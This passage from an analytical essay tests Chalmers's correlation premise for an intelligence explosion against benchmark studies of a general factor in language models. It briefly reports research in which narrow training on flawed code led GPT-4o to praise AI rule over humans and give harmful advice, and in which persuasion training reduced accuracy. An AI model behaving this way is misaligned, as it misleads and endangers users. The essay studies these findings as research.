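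Human data might help if the systems in question were minds very much like ours. An emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, should have roughly that person's abilities, so correlations among people should also appear among emulations of those people. But such minds seem poor candidates for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers points out that once an emulation is accurate enough, making it more accurate does not make it more intelligent. He thinks engineers might modify emulations or enhance living brains, but he expects biological brains to reach limits of speed and perhaps of structure. He expects systems not based on brains to overtake them. The further a modified brain departs from an ordinary one, the less we can infer about it from human correlations.

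Human data can't show that the correlation exists in any other type of mind. At most, they could suggest where to look for it, for example among systems that learn many skills by one method.

Even if a suitable type exists, developers might not build it. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* questions the assumption that the best way to achieve something in one field is to build a general intelligence and let it specialise. If a specialised system is cheaper than an all-round one and designs AI equally well, a company in a race may prefer it. Chalmers would class this as a manifestation obstacle, because the capacity to build the all-round system would still exist.

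### Building a capacity instead of having it

The history of games supports Chalmers's second weakening, which replaces H with H′, the ability to build systems that have H. In 1959 Arthur Samuel reported that a computer could learn to play better draughts than the person who wrote its program. The team that built Deep Blue could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. In these cases the designers had modest H but very high H′, so even if design ability correlated only weakly with a target capacity, good designers could still build systems that have it.

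Some design methods also work for many targets. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* notes that a variant of the first algorithm to master Go later broke records in chess, and the same algorithm excelled at Atari video games. Its designers did not have to become experts in each game. If this were typical, H′ would rise with design capacity for a wide range of capacities, even in designers as strange as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect.

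However, all these games have rules that determine who has won. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours of training, and every game ended in a result that the program could learn from. Someone trying to build a system with good political judgement would have much slower and less clear feedback to work with. If it takes ten years to see whether a major decision has worked out, a politician with a 40-year career gets about four chances to make a decision, see the result and learn from it. Even then, we don't know what would have happened otherwise, and people with different values will disagree about whether the outcome was good.

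We can estimate how much poor feedback matters. Suppose a developer builds 1,000 candidate systems, rates their judgement and keeps the one with the highest rating. If the candidates' true abilities and the ratings both follow normal distributions, the highest rating will average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. That system's true ability will average r × 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, where r is the correlation between ratings and true ability.

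| Correlation between rating and true ability | Best-rated of 1,000 candidates | Best-rated of 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (a decisive test, as in chess) | 3.24 | 4.86 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

A developer who picks the best of a million candidates using ratings that correlate with true ability at only 0.2 gets less than a third of the improvement that a perfect test gives with a thousand. Matching that improvement with the same ratings would take about 10⁵⁸ candidates. Real designers don't work by pure trial and error, and one who understood what good judgement consists of could do much better, but we don't have that understanding either.

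We can check some parts of political judgement, such as forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts. On average, the experts were less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends. He could show this because he had asked about events that either happened or didn't. A designer could use thousands of such questions to build an excellent forecaster, but would find it much harder to score decisions about which outcomes to aim for and when to compromise.

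The available measure of wisdom is the opinion of human raters, as in Grossmann's studies. A developer who selects systems by such ratings may get systems that are good at sounding wise. Persuasion can be measured directly, by checking whether an audience changed its mind. So developers might be able to build persuasive systems long before they can build wise ones, and raters would then have more trouble telling the two apart.

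People can sometimes recognise good judgement that they could not have produced. Someone who would never have thought of a compromise may still see that it is fair, and a designer could use this ability to build systems somewhat wiser than itself. It is less clear how far this process can go. Once a system's reasons are too complicated for the designer to follow, the designer can judge its advice only by the results, which may take years to appear.

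Chalmers's own example, happiness, is at least as hard to check as wisdom. A designer would need some way to tell whether a system was happy, and a system that said it was happy might only be repeating what it had learned to say. The move from H to H′ therefore helps less with happiness than with chess.

The second weakening also changes the conclusion. If G tracks H itself, better designers will have more of the target capacity whether or not anyone intended it, but if G tracks only H′, someone has to decide to build systems that have that capacity. This matters most for capacities such as wisdom, because a developer can make a system better at design without making it wiser.

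## Do today's AI systems show a general factor, and does design ability belong to it?

Both versions of the correlation premise are claims about artificial systems, and enough of these systems now exist to measure directly. Most of the evidence comes from large language models, neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. Developers and independent testers score the models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks in fields such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

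### Models as test-takers

Researchers look for an AI general factor the way psychologists look for g, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes this analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive, so finding an AI general factor doesn't show that models think as people do.

Many of these studies use principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variance. If there are k benchmarks and every pair correlates at r, its share of the variance is

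(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 60 per cent of the variance across five benchmarks and 51 per cent across 40. With five uncorrelated benchmarks, the share is still 20 per cent. A high share from a few benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence of a general factor than the same share from many.

### One factor or several

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 early models on 27 tasks. The largest model was more than a thousand times the size of the smallest. Most of the correlations between tasks were positive, and the average was 0.56. Three factors together accounted for 82 per cent of the variance: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The statistical model fitted the data poorly, as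 Burnell and colleagues expected with so few language models.

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models on 12 benchmarks. According to Krakauer, they found one dominant factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. They interpreted it as achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than skill at unfamiliar problems.

The *ADELE technical blog* treats the conflict between the three-factor and one-factor results as a sign that researchers have not met the preconditions for this kind of analysis. One precondition is a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI systems may need a different one.

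The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Burnell and colleagues' three factors also correlate with one another. Comprehension correlates with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. Reasoning and language modelling correlate at only 0.22, and with 29 models the true correlation could easily be zero. A general factor could still underlie all three, as g underlies the broad human abilities.

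Two more recent studies found a single factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, and only 19 models had results on all five core benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance among those 19.

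The table compares the four results. "About" marks an average correlation worked out from the share of variance.

| Models | Benchmarks | Average correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 (2023) | 27 | 0.56 | 82% for three factors |
| 591 (2024) | 12 | about 0.65 | 66% for one factor |
| 156 (2026) | 10 | about 0.75 | 75% for one factor |
| 19 (2026) | 5 | about 0.88 | 90% for the first component |

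A single factor explains more of the variance in models' benchmark scores than the 40 to 50 per cent that g typically explains in human test scores. The positive correlations among benchmarks are therefore stronger than those among human tests, at least before we allow for the ways in which models differ from a random sample of people.

### Has the general factor become weaker?

Krakauer also argues that the AI general factor has declined. He grouped the models by release date and repeated the analysis within each period, using four benchmarks that covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. The first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among seven from the next six months, and 64 per cent among four from September 2024 onwards. He attributes the fall to specialisation, including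 the arrival of reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before they answer.

A real decline would count against the correlation premise, because recent models are our best guide to future ones. But the last figure is almost no evidence either way. If four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still account for about 60 per cent of the variance on average. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few for a statistical test.

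His better evidence comes from adding a fifth benchmark, graduate-level science questions, and comparing two periods with seven models each. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 77 per cent. Seven models is still a small sample, and the correlations may have fallen only because the benchmarks had become too easy for the best models.

Krakauer also concludes that models gain in one capability partly at the expense of others. He subtracted the first component, the general factor, from the five benchmark scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24.

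The subtraction would produce this average even if there were no trade-off. The first component is almost an equal average of the five scores, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that vary equally and always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −1/4. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate science (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53), which suggests group factors like those in human test batteries.

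Krakauer reports that, across models, scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, correlate at only 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. He suggests that the two skills are nearly independent. Of his correlations, this one looks especially damaging to the premise.

This figure comes from a set of six benchmarks on which only nine models have complete results, so the margin of error would run from about −0.64 to 0.69. MMLU-Pro is also fairly new, so the models tested on it are more alike than the full sample, and the better ones score around 90 per cent on HumanEval, which leaves little room for differences. HumanEval correlates at 0.76 to 0.79 with MMLU, the easier test on which MMLU-Pro is based, even after Krakauer adjusts for release date. Harder questions of the same kind are unlikely to require a completely separate capacity.

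### Newer models and larger models

Release date could make benchmark scores correlate, just as age makes shoe size correlate with vocabulary among children, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at almost everything. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks (a rank correlation compares the order of the models instead of their exact scores). It warns that benchmarks with results from many years will tend to correlate more strongly. One of these benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order.

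Krakauer removed this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only how far each model scored above or below it. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. All ten correlations among the five core benchmarks were still positive afterwards, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. So models that score well for their release date on one benchmark tend to do so on the others.

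Size is harder to deal with. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, analysed 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 difficult tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects that people swap. The average rank correlation was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's size predicts, it was 0.48, and the largest component had shrunk by only a fifth. (The sample is less impressive than it sounds, because many models on such leaderboards are modified copies of others.)

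Kearns still concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks share. A second analysis included model size and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped curve along which scores rise. It produced three main factors instead of one dominant factor, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

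But another of Kearns's analyses rescaled the scores without including size, and the shares were almost the same, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The rescaling therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Size also predicted only 47 per cent of the variance in that factor, so most of that variance must reflect something else, such as better data or training methods.

Whether we should remove the effect of size depends on how developers get better AI designers. A release date doesn't make a model better at anything, but a larger network can learn more from its training data, whatever the subject. Size, together with the computing power needed to train a large model, may be the nearest thing language models have to the single resource that some psychologists looked for as an explanation of g. If developers get better AI designers by making models larger, the correlation that comes from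 size is part of what the premise requires. If they instead improve how models learn to do AI research, the correlation among models of equal size is a better guide.

### Deep or contingent

Two other differences from human testing remain after we allow for date and size. Developers train most language models on overlapping collections of internet text, so models may learn the same mixture of subjects. Developers also work to improve their models on all the benchmarks they know customers and rivals watch, whereas people aren't bred to do well on IQ tests.

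Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do on very different tasks, so a developer who improves one capacity improves them all. In the "contingent" world, each capacity requires separate work, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay for the work.

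In the contingent world, an AI system could become much better at design without getting better at persuasion. The correlation premise would hold only as long as someone kept working on the other capacities.

AI has precedents for both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could do nothing else. Early language models overtook specialised systems at many language tasks, although their developers had trained them only to predict text.

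Epoch AI also analyzed its own collection of benchmark scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance and had a positive weight on every benchmark listed. Many scores were missing, so Epoch AI estimated them from those of similar models, which may have made this component look stronger. A second component was on the border of statistical significance. Models high on it did well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer through many steps, but relatively badly at vision and the hardest mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, which had concentrated on agentic coding.

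Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries. If improving one capacity reliably improved the rest, much of that spending would be unnecessary. But developers might buy such data even in a fairly deep world, because training directly on a task is usually the quickest way to get better at it.

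### Is the AI general factor the same thing as g?

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, claims that the general factor in language models has nothing in common with human g. Reddy presents this as a theorem, which says the factor is a function of correlations in the training data, architectural constraints, sensitivity to prompt wording, and how models split text into pieces.

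Reddy does not prove the theorem or specify its function, and neither measures the four influences nor analyses how benchmarks correlate across models. The test results are also inconsistent, since the abstract puts the models' accuracy on questions of acquired knowledge close to zero in one sentence and at 100 per cent in the next. The list of influences doesn't rule out a resemblance to g either, because schooling can make many human capacities rise together, just as training data may in models.

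Haznitrama and colleagues provide better evidence that models differ from people here. They gave ten recent models matrix puzzles, which are among the best measures of g in people. Scores on a version with pictures correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. In people, we would expect matrix puzzle scores to correlate strongly with an average of so many mental tests.

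With at most ten models, the true correlation could be quite high. The models were also much worse with images than with text, so the puzzles may have measured their ability to process images more than their reasoning. When Haznitrama and colleagues combined the matrix puzzles with tests of working memory and of adapting to changed rules, the total score had a correlation of 0.86 with the benchmark average. The AI general factor seems to have something in common with what human tests measure, although a test strongly related to one general factor may be only weakly related to the other.

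Both factors depend on which people or models are in the sample. In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure of generality that avoids this because it applies to a single system. Researchers arrange tasks by difficulty and record how often the system succeeds at each level. Suppose two systems each solve 50 of 100 tasks. If one solves the 50 easiest and the other solves half the tasks at every level, the first is more general, because we can predict its success from difficulty alone. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard recommend a version of this measure in *On the Measure of a Model* (2025).

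An AI that was very capable at design and also general in this sense could do science or persuade people at tasks as difficult as its design work. But Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measures to people, animals and AI systems, and found that very specialised systems can be highly capable. The measure also needs a single scale of difficulty for every kind of task, but tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines.

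### Design ability and the other capacities

Design ability seems to belong to the AI general factor, as far as benchmarks measure it. Of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's first component, WeirdML comes closest to AI design, because it tests whether models can write programs that solve unusual machine-learning problems. Its weight is 0.26, in the middle of a range from 0.19 to 0.30. Four other tests of writing or improving code have weights between 0.22 and 0.29, compared with 0.30 for graduate-level science and 0.28 for competition mathematics.

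Epoch AI also sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other tasks. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. A model's rank on one coding test therefore predicts its rank on tests in other fields almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. People's scores on individual mental tests seldom correlate this strongly.

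However, nearly all of these benchmarks consist of problems whose answers a computer can check, so a model can do well on them without being able to choose a promising research question or judge whether an experiment was worth running. The benchmarks cover the target capacities even less well. They include plenty of science and mathematics but almost no persuasion or wise judgement. Existing benchmarks can also rank models differently. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and found that models with higher puzzle scores did not always have higher ratings.

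Nobody seems to have scored a large group of models on both AI research and persuasion, but we have some evidence about persuasion alone. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Models trained with more computing power were more persuasive, but training models specifically to persuade and telling them how to argue had larger effects. The training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent and the instructions by up to 27 per cent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

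These results fit a weak general factor, with a large part of performance specific to each ability. Developers can make a model more persuasive without making it better at design. This is consistent with loose tracking, which claims only that systems good at design tend to have the target capacity, not the reverse. But it suggests that persuasion depends heavily on what developers train for.

Forecasting results look more favourable to the premise. In 2024 Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced ForecastBench, which tests models on questions about events that have not yet happened, and found that models with higher LMArena ratings tended to forecast better. As in the other benchmarks, every question eventually has a right answer.

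Calibration, or how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy, seems less closely related to the general factor. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues extracted a general component from the scores of many models and compared it with measures of safety. Models that scored high on this component did better on tests of ethical knowledge but were hardly better calibrated.

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model solved 69 per cent of the problems on a benchmark of real software repairs in the company's own tests, compared with 49 per cent for its predecessor, o1. On a set of questions about people, o3 gave more correct answers than o1 (59 against 47 per cent) but also more false ones (33 against 16 per cent), because it left fewer questions unanswered. Its coding and knowledge had improved, but it had become worse at judging when to answer. One pair of models can't establish a general pattern, but it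 shows that capacities don't always improve together, even between successive models from the same company.

### Training a model on one skill

Like correlations across people, correlations across models don't show whether improving one skill improves the others. In Burnell and colleagues' data, larger models were better on all three factors, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.70 between the factors and the logarithm of size. Models that developers had trained to follow instructions were better at reasoning (0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). Making a model larger is like giving a person more hours to practise, while this kind of training is partly like moving hours from one skill to another.

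Researchers can also train copies of the same model differently, an experiment that would be impossible on people. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues first tested more than 20 models that developers had trained to reason. For most of the models that had improved at mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other fields.

Huan and colleagues then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Some copies learned to imitate worked solutions, and they often lost general abilities. Others learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries its own solutions and gets a reward when the answer is right. These copies improved in other fields as well. How far a skill spreads therefore depends on the training method, even when the starting model and the subject are the same.

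This is more encouraging for the correlation premise than the human studies of far transfer, which found almost none. But the other tests mostly covered science, coding, planning and following instructions, and success at these often depends on working carefully through a series of steps. We can't tell from the experiment whether practice in mathematics improves persuasion or judgement.

Programming is closer to design. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues trained otherwise similar models with and without computer code in their data. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent and general knowledge by up to 4.2 per cent, and made the models about 12 times better at programming. Learning to program thus helped with other things, but much less than it helped with programming itself.

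Narrow training can also have unwelcome effects outside its subject. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful advice and praised the idea of AI ruling over humans in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. This did not happen when the examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for teaching. So capacities and habits inside a language model are connected, but improving one needn't improve the others, and training a system to write code could make its judgement worse.

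### Language models as one type of system

Language models are the most promising candidate so far for the self-perpetuating type of system that Chalmers's weaker premise needs. We can define them by their architecture and training without mentioning any target capacity, and among these models, design ability correlates strongly with many other measured skills.

Loose tracking allows no exceptions, though, and a developer can train a language model almost entirely on code. Epoch AI mentions existing specialised programming models, such as OpenAI's Codex series. Such a model could become an excellent designer while remaining poor at persuasion. We could exclude it by restricting the type to broadly trained models, but "broad" would have to mean that the training covers the target capacities, which comes close to guaranteeing the correlation by definition.

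So far, new designs have changed the AI general factor very little. Krakauer emphasizes DeepSeek V3, a December 2024 model that activates only part of its network for each piece of text. Adding it to the analysis rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees, which he describes as a change in what it means for a model to be generally intelligent. But the cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994, so the benchmarks had almost the same weights as before. Removing this one model from the full sample has nearly as large an effect.

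All of these models are still variations on the transformer, and all learned from human writing. That writing covers science, arguments, plans and quarrels, so a system that learns to predict it picks up something about each. A later AI that designs AI systems might find a better source of training. AlphaGo learned first from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. If an AI designer learned mainly from its own experiments in building AI systems, it would have no obvious reason to learn how people persuade one another or settle a dispute.

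Developers could still add the missing capacities, and automated researchers would lower the cost. In the contingent world, this would be the only way to keep the other capacities rising because, as Epoch AI puts it, every improvement on every benchmark has to be paid for. Capacities such as wisdom would probably cost the most to add, because success at them is hard to check.
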